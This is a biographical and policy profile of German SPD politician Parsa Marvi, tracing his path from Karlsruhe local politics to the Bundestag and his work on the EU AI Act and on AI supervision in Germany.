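# Parsa Marvi: from Karlsruhe local politics to SPD digital policy in the Bundestag

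## What did Parsa Marvi do before he entered the Bundestag?

Parsa Marvi, born in Tehran in 1982, is a Social Democratic (SPD) politician from Karlsruhe who has sat in the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, since 2021. Before that, he worked at a telecommunications company for ten years and served on a city council for more than seven. In his first term in the Bundestag, he helped handle the EU's AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems according to their risk, for the SPD's members of parliament. By September 2026, he was also a deputy chair of the SPD in the state of Baden-Württemberg, according to the Schwarzwälder Bote's *SPD-Veranstaltung mit Parsa Marvi* (2026).

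### Work at MLP and 1&1

There is little public information about Marvi's early years. The fullest account he gave of himself before 2021 is a one-page entry in SPD Baden-Württemberg's *Kandidatinnen und Kandidaten für die Landesliste zur Wahl zum 19. Deutschen Bundestag* (2017), a booklet in which the party's candidates for parliament introduced themselves to the delegates. Neither that entry nor Karlsruhe's council papers name a school, a subject or a degree, or describe what he did at MLP, the financial advice company where he worked from 2006 to 2011. OpenSanctions, a database of people in public office, lists only a job, "broadband product manager", under "education".

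Marvi worked at 1&1, an internet and telephone company, from 2011 to 2021. In March 2017 he headed the department for DSL product management at 1&1 Internet AG in Karlsruhe. DSL is broadband over telephone lines, and product management means deciding what a company offers its customers and on what terms. He described himself to the delegates as a manager in a technology group with 8,000 employees, and said the post had taught him a good deal about what employees and families need. So he knew the digital economy from the commercial side. Nothing in the entry suggests that he wrote software or did research.

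### The SPD and the Karlsruhe city council

Marvi said in 2017 that he had been active in the SPD since 1999, when he was sixteen or seventeen, and had never regretted it. By August 2021 he chaired the party's Karlsruhe district association.

He won his first elected office in 2014, a seat on the Karlsruhe city council (Gemeinderat). The council governs the city together with the mayor. It passes the budget, sets local taxes and fees, decides what may be built where, and oversees the companies and institutions that the city owns or backs. It does not decide broad questions of technology, labour or university law, which the federal and state parliaments settle.

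Marvi took 48,585 votes in the 2014 Karlsruhe council election, more than any other candidate. In council elections in Baden-Württemberg, each voter has as many votes as there are seats, 48 in Karlsruhe, and may give up to three of them to one person on any party's list. His total therefore came from at least 16,195 people, and probably from many more. It still shows that he was personally popular, since voters can pass over some names on a party's list and give more votes to others.

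He led the council's SPD group from then until he left, and was re-elected to the council in 2019. Most of what is known about his work there comes from Mayor Frank Mentrup's farewell to him at the session of 7 December 2021. The minutes, Stadt Karlsruhe's *Niederschrift 32. Plenarsitzung des Gemeinderates* (2021), record that Marvi was also the group's spokesman on finance and public safety. He had most recently sat on the main committee and the committees for personnel, public facilities and building. He also belonged to a "structural commission" and to the land reallocation committee, which redraws plot boundaries so that people can build on the plots.

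Until 2021 Marvi also sat on the supervisory board of Sparkasse Karlsruhe, the local savings bank, a natural position for a finance spokesman. Such savings banks are public institutions backed by municipalities, and councillors sit on their boards to oversee the management, as they do at municipal utilities and housing companies.

A council seat in Karlsruhe is an honorary office without a salary, and Marvi kept his job at 1&1 throughout.

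#### When did he become a German citizen?

The date given online for Marvi's naturalisation, 2020, is probably wrong. He had sat on a council in Baden-Württemberg since 2014, which only Germans and citizens of other EU countries may do. Only Germans can stand for the Bundestag, and the SPD presented him as its candidate for the constituency of Karlsruhe-Stadt in March 2017, so he was already German by then unless the party chose an ineligible candidate.

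### His positions in local politics

Mentrup's farewell speech is also the best guide to what Marvi cared about on the council. The mayor credited him with particular commitment to four things:

- more social housing in the city
- better equipment for schools, after-school care and day nurseries
- funding for culture
- environmental questions

Mentrup also traced Marvi's politics to his childhood. Marvi had come with his family from Iran, a country with little freedom of opinion, and had said he wanted to give something back through his work for democracy.

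Farewell speeches tend to be favorable, and this one names fields of work but no votes, motions or sums of money. It shows where he put his effort, but not whether Karlsruhe got more social housing because of him. None of the four subjects is digital policy.

In August 2021, during his second campaign for the Bundestag, Marvi called for the abolition of the Wissenschaftszeitvertragsgesetz, the federal law on fixed-term contracts in universities and research institutes. The regional daily BNN (2021) reported his demand, based on an SPD press release. Parliament had passed the law in 2007 and revised it in 2016. It was supposed to limit the repeated use of temporary contracts for researchers, but the share of academic staff on such contracts rose by four percentage points. Marvi concluded that the law had failed. He said that researchers who reached the maximum period often got no permanent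 post and faced an uncertain future, with a real risk of unemployment. The rise alone does not prove that the law caused the problem, since universities might have used even more temporary contracts without it, but it is a fair objection to a law meant to limit them.

In the 2017 booklet, during his first run for a federal seat, Marvi called for the state to take an active part in the changes that digitalisation was bringing to working life. He thought work could adapt better to the needs of families, but he also saw a danger that people could lose jobs and prosperity, so he wanted early investment in employees' skills and knowledge. This is a classic Social Democratic view of technology, centred on workers and training. His entry does not mention AI or rules for the technology itself. He gave as much weight to his experience in Karlsruhe as to digitalisation, and promised to strengthen local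 government, which he called the foundation of democracy.

### Leaving the council

He did not enter the Bundestag that year. After the election of 26 September 2021, SPD Baden-Württemberg's *Bundestagswahl am 26.09.2021* (2021) listed him among the party's new members of the Bundestag. On 5 October he wrote to the city that he wanted to give up his council seat.

Baden-Württemberg law treats a council seat as a civic duty. A councillor can resign only for an important reason, and the council decides whether there is one. Stadt Karlsruhe's *Zusammensetzung des Gemeinderates* (2021), the paper prepared for that decision, gives Marvi's reason: sessions in Berlin would often clash with those in Karlsruhe, and he could no longer do the job fully and responsibly. The law accepts frequent absence for work as one such reason. The council agreed unanimously, and he left at the end of December. David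 Hermanns, next on the SPD's list from the 2019 council election, took the seat on 1 January 2022.

His committee places took a little longer to fill. Stadt Karlsruhe's *Umbesetzung von Ausschüssen und sonstigen Gremien* (2022) explains that state law does not let a council replace a single member of a decision-making committee. The council has to appoint the whole committee again, so the members who were staying also had to be reappointed.

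Mentrup joked in December that it seemed to be a tradition for the top vote-winners in Karlsruhe's council elections to slip away to the Bundestag. He also told the council that Marvi wanted to work above all on digitalisation and artificial intelligence there.

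## How did he enter the Bundestag, and what posts has he held there?

Marvi ran in the Karlsruhe-Stadt constituency in 2021 and 2025 and lost both times to Zoe Mayer of the Greens. He still has a seat because he ranked high enough on the SPD's state list, the candidates with whom the party fills its seats in a federal state.

### How a losing candidate gets a seat

German voters have two votes. The first goes to a constituency candidate, and the candidate with the most of these votes finishes first in the constituency. The second goes to a party's state list and decides how many seats each party gets. A party's constituency seats count towards its total, and the rest go to the candidates on its list in order, skipping anyone who already has a constituency seat. Candidates may stand both in a constituency and on a list, as all 37 people on the SPD's 2025 list in Baden-Württemberg did.

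The SPD won 898,778 second votes in Baden-Württemberg in 2025, or 14.2% of the total, according to the official final count in Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg's *Endgültige Ergebnisse der Wahl zum 21. Deutschen Bundestag am 23. Februar 2025* (2025). Votes for parties below the national 5% threshold earn no seats, and without them the SPD's share was about 16.5%. Baden-Württemberg has 79 of the 630 seats in the Bundestag, and 16.5% of 79 is about 13. (The full procedure first divides the seats nationally and then among the states, but it gives the same result here.) No SPD candidate in the state came first in a constituency, so all thirteen seats went to the first thirteen people on the party's state list, including Marvi, who was eighth.

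Voters who helped elect Marvi through the SPD's list may not have noticed, because a ballot paper shows only the first five names on each list. Juniorwahl (2025), a project that runs mock elections in schools, printed a ballot for Karlsruhe-Stadt with Marvi's name in the first-vote column. The second-vote column, which won him his seat, shows five other names beside the SPD's list.

### The 2021 and 2025 elections

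These were the first votes for the four strongest parties in Karlsruhe-Stadt:

| Candidate or party | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Zoe Mayer (Greens) | 47,473 (30.0%) | 51,306 (30.6%) |
| CDU | 30,921 (19.5%) | 39,597 (23.6%) |
| Parsa Marvi (SPD) | 33,630 (21.3%) | 25,553 (15.3%) |
| AfD | 10,811 (6.8%) | 22,986 (13.7%) |

In 2021 Marvi came second in his constituency, almost 14,000 votes behind Mayer, but entered the Bundestag through the SPD's state list. The party won 22 seats in Baden-Württemberg that year, 21 of them through the list. He was probably twelfth on it, because SPD Baden-Württemberg placed him twelfth among its 22 successful candidates, in an order that is neither alphabetical nor geographical and appears to follow the list.

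Party delegates adopted a new list for the next election on 15 December 2024, ten weeks before the vote. SPD Baden-Württemberg placed Marvi eighth, behind Jasmina Hostert from Böblingen and ahead of Isabel Cademartori from Mannheim. The place was safe, because he would have lost his seat only if the party's vote in the state had fallen to roughly half of what it got.

He needed that safety less than some colleagues did, but his constituency result was poor. He lost about 8,000 votes although turnout rose, dropped to third place behind the CDU, and finished only some 2,600 votes ahead of the AfD. Most of this was due to the SPD's decline. Across Baden-Württemberg, its candidates fell from 21.0% of first votes in 2021 to 15.8% in 2025. He did slightly better than that average in 2021 and slightly worse in 2025.

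His personal popularity in council elections did not carry over either. In both years he received slightly fewer first votes than his party received second votes in the constituency. Mayer, by contrast, won almost 10,900 more first votes in 2025 than the Greens won second votes. Some of the extra votes probably came from supporters of the Left party, whose candidate received about 5,400 fewer votes than the party's list.

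The reverse of Marvi's case also occurred in the 2025 election, when some candidates came first in their constituencies but got no seat. Under a new electoral law, a candidate who comes first gets a seat only if the party's second votes cover it. The CDU came first in 35 of Baden-Württemberg's 38 constituencies, but its second votes covered only 29 of them. In Mannheim, the CDU candidate came first with 24.7% but got no seat, while Cademartori, who lost there, entered parliament from ninth place on the SPD list.

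The thirteen seats were too few for all the sitting members to return. Robin Mesarosch, who had served on the Digital Committee with Marvi, was eighteenth on the list and lost his seat.

### His committees from 2021 to 2025

Bundestag committees do most of the detailed work on German laws. One committee takes the lead on a bill, and other committees give an opinion if the bill affects their subjects. A full member has a regular seat and vote, while a deputy stands in when a full member of the same parliamentary group is absent.

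In the 20th term, from 2021 to 2025, Marvi was a full member of the Digital Committee and the Finance Committee and a deputy member of the Economic Affairs Committee, according to *Ausschussbesetzung in der 20. Wahlperiode*, an overview by the SPD's Bundestag members from Baden-Württemberg. Both full seats suited his background in telecommunications and municipal finance.

### The digital policy working group and its rapporteurs

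Each parliamentary group decides its positions before a committee meets. The SPD parliamentary group, made up of all SPD members of the Bundestag, prepares its positions on digital policy in a working group called the AG Digitales. Members of the working group each take a subject, such as AI or telecommunications, and become the parliamentary group's rapporteur (Berichterstatter) for it.

The CDU/CSU, the SPD's coalition partner since 2025, has a similar structure. Its lists of rapporteurs, published by Table.Briefings, cover 23 working groups, including one for digital affairs and state modernisation. The working groups largely match the Bundestag's committees.

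Marvi was a rapporteur, responsible for a narrower subject than the spokesperson who represents the SPD parliamentary group on digital policy as a whole. Jens Zimmermann was the spokesperson in 2022, and by October 2025 the role had passed to Johannes Schätzl. Table.Media's *SPD warns of legal limitations to Dobrindt's cyber defense plans* (2025) describes Schätzl's cautious reaction to the interior minister's plans.

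"Rapporteur" has two easily confused meanings in the Bundestag. A parliamentary group's rapporteur covers a subject over a longer period, follows developments, drafts the group's line, negotiates with other groups and speaks publicly on the subject. This role is separate from that of spokesperson. An SPD-Fraktion press release on tax fraud, for example, quotes Frauke Heiligenstadt as the group's finance spokesperson and Ingo Vogel as the rapporteur responsible for the matter.

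A committee rapporteur handles a single bill or motion, and the job ends when the committee has finished with it. Each parliamentary group normally supplies one. For example, the Bundestag Defence Committee's agenda *Tagesordnung 16. Sitzung* (2025) lists five rapporteurs from five groups for a Green motion to give Ukraine the Russian state assets frozen in the West. In the committee that leads on a bill, the rapporteurs also write the report on which the full Bundestag bases its debate and vote.

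The same person often does both jobs, because a group tends to send its expert on a subject when a bill on it arrives. But being a group's rapporteur means only that colleagues rely on a member for a subject, not that the member steered a particular law through parliament. Marvi was a rapporteur for his group on the AI Act. The European Parliament and the EU's member governments passed that act, so the Bundestag had no bill of its own to amend.

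### His posts since 2025

Marvi stayed on the Finance Committee after the 2025 election. The Bundestag's minutes of the committee's 4 September 2025 meeting, *Kurzprotokoll der 4. Sitzung* (2025), list him among the seven full SPD members who took part.

His current membership of the Digital Committee, now the Committee on Digital Affairs and State Modernisation, is less certain. A short online biography lists him on both committees "since" 2021, but it relies on his Bundestag page from June 2022, so it is no evidence for the present term. Early in the new term he spoke in a plenary debate in which Schätzl and Armand Zorn also spoke for the SPD. He probably still works on digital policy, then, though members can speak about a committee's subjects without sitting on it.

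Schätzl is the group's spokesperson on digital policy and Heiligenstadt on finance, so Marvi does not hold that post in either of his two main fields. He is a deputy chair of the SPD in Baden-Württemberg.

### Finance

The best-documented example of Marvi's work outside digital policy is that same Finance Committee meeting in September 2025, a 38-minute special session held by video. It covered two bills introduced by the governing CDU/CSU and SPD. One set up a special fund of up to 500 billion euros for infrastructure and climate neutrality, which parliament had changed the constitution to allow. The other, a companion law to the 2025 budget, dealt among other things with the exemption of defence spending from Germany's debt limit. The Budget Committee was mainly responsible for both bills, and the Finance Committee had to give its opinion.

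Heiligenstadt, speaking for the SPD, argued that the money would allow badly needed investment in schools, nurseries, hospitals, railways and roads. The Greens had helped make the constitutional change possible but doubted that the fund would lead to much additional investment, and they wanted to bar it from paying for measures that harm the climate. The AfD objected to the debt. The Left party wanted more public investment but thought the sums would amount to little when spread over some 10,800 municipalities. That objection concerned local government, which Marvi had promised in 2017 to strengthen.

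The committee recommended both bills with the votes of the CDU/CSU and SPD and rejected the Greens' amendment. Its acting chair, Christian Görke, asked the groups for their votes and was then to check whether any member disagreed with their own group. The Bundestag minutes contain no dissent from the SPD, so Marvi evidently supported both bills and opposed the amendment. They also contain no contribution from him to the discussion. If he helped shape the SPD's position on the fund, he would have done so earlier, inside the parliamentary group.

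## What has he said and done about AI regulation?

As the SPD parliamentary group's rapporteur on the AI Act, Marvi argued for bans on the most intrusive uses of AI, a broad definition of high-risk systems and independent checks on those systems. The EU adopted only part of this in 2024. Any influence he had on the law came through the German government, which negotiated it in the Council, the body of the EU's member governments.

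The AI Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do. It bans a few, such as social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour and treating those who score badly unfairly. High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must meet requirements on data, documentation and human oversight. Providers must make clear that chatbots are machines, and most other uses face few or no new duties. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

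### His demands in 2022 and early 2023

The European Commission proposed the AI law in April 2021, and the member governments were still working out their position when Marvi first commented on it. On 1 April 2022, he and Jens Zimmermann, digital policy spokesperson for the SPD parliamentary group (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion), issued a joint statement, the group's *KI-Verordnung* (2022). They asked the German government to push for rules that would allow innovation and protect fundamental rights. They hoped the EU could set a world standard, as they thought it had done with its data protection law.

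The two men said AI should not be used for social scoring or for facial recognition in public spaces. They also wanted a public register of AI systems, so that people would know where they are used, particularly by public authorities, and a right to have decisions explained and corrected. They added that Germany should set up a supervisory authority early, as some other countries were doing.

In September 2022 the Czech Republic was chairing the Council, and its compromise text would have made it easier for AI systems to stay out of the high-risk class. The German government objected, and Marvi backed the objection on 26 September in SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *KI-Regulierung als Chance für Vertrauen und Wettbewerb* (2022), arguing that the change would create a "backdoor" for providers of risky applications. The change mattered because most of the law's duties for AI systems apply only to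 the high-risk class.

He made three further demands in the same statement:

- Providers should tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, whether in customer service or in a job application.
- Where necessary, providers should explain how an algorithm reached its decision.
- Someone independent should check that high-risk systems meet the law's requirements.

The member governments agreed in December 2022 on a common position that narrowed the definition of AI and exempted systems whose output plays only a minor part in a decision. The SPD parliamentary group responded in January with twelve points on the negotiations. Its press release of 18 January, SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *KI-Verordnung* (2023), does not list them, but Marvi's statement there suggests their direction. He called for "red lines: no social scoring, no emotion recognition and no biometric recognition" in public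 spaces. He also wanted the EU to keep the wide definition of AI and resist any weakening of the high-risk class.

The second rapporteur, Armand Zorn, spoke in the same release about legal certainty for companies and the rights of workers and consumers. He also asked for a larger high-risk class, while Marvi asked only that it not shrink.

### Generative AI

The Commission's original draft had no rules for generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the Digital Committee held a public hearing on generative AI on 24 May 2023. Marvi asked the first questions. According to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023), he asked what information about training data the public needs, how to make it understandable, and whether AI-generated content can be reliably labelled.

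Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute compared such information to the label on a tin of soup. She said developers should disclose where their data came from, how they tested it and who paid for the tests. But she added that a label helps only people who understand the ingredients, and that it does not excuse anyone for selling poisonous soup. She supported a duty to label AI-generated content. She conceded that some people would remove the labels, so she suggested making it illegal to remove a watermark.

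Marvi then said that China was regulating towards socialist AI and that Elon Musk wanted a "TruthGPT". He asked how a society could negotiate its way to democratic generative AI and what role multilateral institutions should play. Wachter replied that AI is not an alien that people must persuade to share their values. She said developers build values into it with every design decision, for instance when they train facial recognition only on white faces, so people who think differently from one another need to be in the laboratory from the start. She did not address the role of multilateral institutions.

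In the second round he turned to work, his main digital theme since 2017. He asked Christian Kellermann, of Berlin's University of Applied Sciences (HTW), how to prepare employees for generative AI and for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Kellermann pointed to works councils, which he said often know better than management what training a workforce needs. Marvi also asked what duties of care companies such as OpenAI should have towards the clickworkers who sort traumatising material for them. Kellermann said that people in Kenya and elsewhere did this for one or two dollars an hour, and that Europe should treat the training of language models as a supply chain. He thought models made under decent conditions could be a competitive advantage.

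Several other experts at the hearing were more worried about the law itself:

- Jonas Andrulis, head of the German AI company Aleph Alpha, wanted as little regulation as possible. He said a maker of general-purpose models cannot foresee or control what its customers do with them.
- Rasmus Rothe, chair of the German AI association, said that uncertainty about the rules was already driving founders and investors to the United States.
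- Philipp Hacker, a law professor, warned that Google and Microsoft could easily bear the fixed costs of compliance while smaller European firms could not.

Hacker's objection is the hardest to dismiss because he supported regulation and had advised the European Parliament on it. He wanted minimum standards for all models and stricter duties mainly where a company uses a model for a risky purpose.

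The European Parliament adopted its position three weeks later, on 14 June. The same day, in SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *KI-Verordnung* (2023), Marvi welcomed it as a strong signal against surveillance and social scoring. He praised its rules for generative AI as the first binding ones to go beyond voluntary commitments, and said they left enough room for innovation in the competition with China and the United States. He gave no evidence for that last claim, which Andrulis and Rothe had disputed.

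### The end of the negotiations

In the autumn of 2023, while the Parliament and the Council were negotiating the final text, the Left party wanted the Bundestag to tell the German government what to push for. The Digital Committee debated the party's motion on 8 November. Marvi partly supported it in his speech, which is printed in the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023). He backed understandable explanations of AI decisions, labelling, more public participation in technical standard-setting, and investment in training. He said these demands pointed in the same direction as his group's January resolution.

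Marvi called other parts of The Left's motion half-baked. The Left wanted the government to press for climate protection, but as far as he knew, the government was already pressing for transparency on energy use and emissions. The Left also proposed adapting the EU's copyright directive. Marvi wanted copyright protection in the AI Act itself as well, including public information about the protected works used in training. Anna Christmann, speaking for the economics ministry, preferred to deal with copyright and AI in separate laws. The final act came closer to Marvi's view, requiring providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law and to publish a summary of their training content.

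Petra Sitte of the Left was most concerned about facial recognition applied to recordings after the event, which she feared would lead to blanket surveillance. Marvi did not respond to this, although his demand in January had covered all biometric recognition in public spaces. Christmann said the government wanted to rule out live identification but took a more nuanced view of identification from recordings.

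Ronja Kemmer of the CDU/CSU objected that emotion recognition can be useful, and gave the example of a project with autistic children in southern Germany. Her objection also applied to one of Marvi's red lines, since the general ban he had asked for in January would have needed an exception for such projects. In the committee, every group except the Left voted to recommend rejecting the motion.

Negotiators in Brussels reached a deal on the night of 8 December. Two days later Marvi and Zorn called it a great success in a joint statement, SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Europäischer Rechtsrahmen für Künstliche Intelligenz verabschiedet* (2023). They regretted that the deal contained no full ban on live biometric identification, but said the Parliament had at least prevented mass surveillance. On general-purpose models, they welcomed the decision not to classify generative AI automatically as high-risk,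 but also the binding rules that would replace self-regulation for the most powerful models.

This second point went against their own government. Germany, France and Italy had jointly proposed mandatory self-regulation for such models shortly before the final talks. On 13 December Marvi asked Franziska Brantner, a state secretary in the economics ministry, how she judged the outcome given that proposal. She answered that the government had never wanted to keep these models out of the law, that it had wanted codes of practice for the smaller ones, and that the deal included them.

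Marvi also doubted the test for the most powerful models, according to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 54. Sitzung* (2023). The deal set the threshold at 10^25 operations of computation in training. Brantner had heard that GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were above it. Marvi pointed out that the trend was towards smaller models and that the law could have looked at use instead. A small model with hundreds of millions of users could do more damage than a large one that hardly anyone uses. Brantner said that other criteria, possibly including user numbers, could count as well. The final law lets the Commission place a model below the threshold in the stricter class, and the number of users is one of the factors it considers.

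He also asked whether Germany could be sure that a judge would have to approve biometric identification. Klaus Meyer-Cabri of the justice ministry explained that no country has to allow live identification, but that any country that does must follow the law's conditions and could probably set stricter ones. Thomas Jarzombek of the CDU/CSU thought the deal combined the "worst of both worlds", because it permitted an infrastructure for biometric surveillance and imposed too much bureaucracy on general-purpose models. Marvi and Zorn left early for a Finance Committee meeting.

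The member governments voted on the text of the AI Act on 2 February 2024. In SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *„Ja“ zum europäischen AI Act* (2024), Marvi and Zorn said they were relieved that the German government was now united behind it. They wrote that, despite the compromises, it would be "fatal" to throw away the results of years of negotiation. They wanted Germany to use the freedom the law leaves to member states, for example to protect people better at work and from remote biometric identification.

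### How much of it became law?

This is how the main demands that Marvi made, alone or jointly, compare with the AI Act as the EU adopted it in 2024:

| Demand | AI Act |
|---|---|
| Ban on social scoring | Yes |
| Ban on emotion recognition | Only at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons |
| Ban on biometric recognition in public spaces | Only for live identification by police, with exceptions |
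| No loosening of the high-risk class | Providers can exempt a system on the high-risk list if they judge that it poses no significant risk |
| Independent checks of high-risk systems | Only for some systems; many providers check their own |
| Duty to tell people they are dealing with AI | Yes, unless it is obvious |
| Right to an explanation | Yes, for significant decisions based on most high-risk systems |
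| Public register of AI systems | An EU database for high-risk systems, partly closed to the public |

He lost most clearly on the high-risk class. The exemption in the final law resembles the backdoor he warned about in 2022, because providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify. They must document their reasoning and register the system, an authority can overrule them, and systems that profile people never qualify. But a provider that wrongly exempts its system may escape the main duties until an authority notices.

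The checks on systems that do count as high-risk have the same weakness. For most of the uses on the law's high-risk list, companies certify themselves. Catelijne Muller of the Dutch organisation ALLAI had told the May 2023 hearing that an outside body should assess high-risk systems, and Zorn had warned in June that companies might end up certifying their own.

Marvi wanted a full ban on live biometric identification by police. He and Zorn wrote in December 2023 that police would be allowed to use it only to search for victims of certain crimes or to avert a terrorist threat. That was too optimistic, because the final law also allows it in the search for suspects of serious crimes. But Kilian Groß of the European Commission explained to the Digital Committee in May 2024 that these exceptions apply only where a member state passes a law to permit them. Germany can therefore have the full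 ban by not passing such a law.

### Who should supervise AI in Germany?

The AI Act applies directly in every EU member state, but each country has to choose the authorities that enforce it. Marvi changed his view of how soon Germany should do this. In April 2022 he and Zimmermann wanted an authority early. In November 2023, when the Left asked the government to name and fund one, he argued against rushing, saying nobody could design a suitable authority before the content of the law was clear. A month later, after the EU reached a deal on the Act, he and Zorn wanted to start discussing the authority immediately, and in February 2024 they counted it among their most urgent issues.

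His November argument was reasonable in itself, since the negotiators had not yet settled what the authority would have to do. But it is hard to reconcile with his 2022 demand, which he made when far less was certain.

The SPD and the economics ministry also seemed to disagree about supervision. Christmann told the committee in November 2023 that supervision should go to the authorities already responsible for each sector, to avoid bottlenecks. Marvi and Zorn wrote in December that they wanted one strong authority with pooled expertise, and that Germany must avoid splitting up responsibilities.

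The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024) shows Marvi less decided at a hearing on 15 May 2024 than he had been in December. He said that existing state and sectoral authorities had proved themselves, but that companies and consumers wanted a single point of contact. He asked Lajla Fetic, an expert on AI governance, which tasks should be central and which should not.

Fetic recommended that a federal authority handle complaints, general monitoring and coordination with the EU, so that consumers would not have to work out which state office was responsible for them. Financial and medical regulators would keep their own fields, where they already had the expertise, and data protection authorities would oversee AI in the justice system. Marvi also asked how the new structures could keep learning and draw on researchers and civil society. Fetic replied that the ministries should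 involve civil society groups while designing the system and pay for their work.

Robert Kilian, head of the AI testing company CertifAI, suggested the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy networks. He feared that state authorities would apply the rules unevenly. Founders had told him this already happened with data protection, where Berlin and Hamburg were stricter than Munich. Kemmer complained that the proposed structure bewildered even people who had worked on the subject for years.

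The KI-MIG, the German law that sets up supervision under the AI Act, makes the Federal Network Agency the central market surveillance authority for AI. The Bundestag passed it on 11 June 2026 with the votes of the CDU/CSU and SPD, more than ten months after the EU's deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming the authorities. A central agency is broadly what Marvi and Zorn had asked for in December 2023, but it came much later than the early start Marvi had wanted in 2022.

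Marvi has made no known statement on the KI-MIG. The SPD's committee rapporteur for the law was Carolin Wagner, who had sat on the Digital Committee with him in the previous term.

The Bundestag debated AI regulation again in September 2026, at the Greens' request. The debate covered how much freedom German developers have and how well the state protects people from AI's risks, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026). It is unclear whether Marvi spoke in either this debate or the one in June. His last known contribution on AI is his questioning of Fetic in May 2024.
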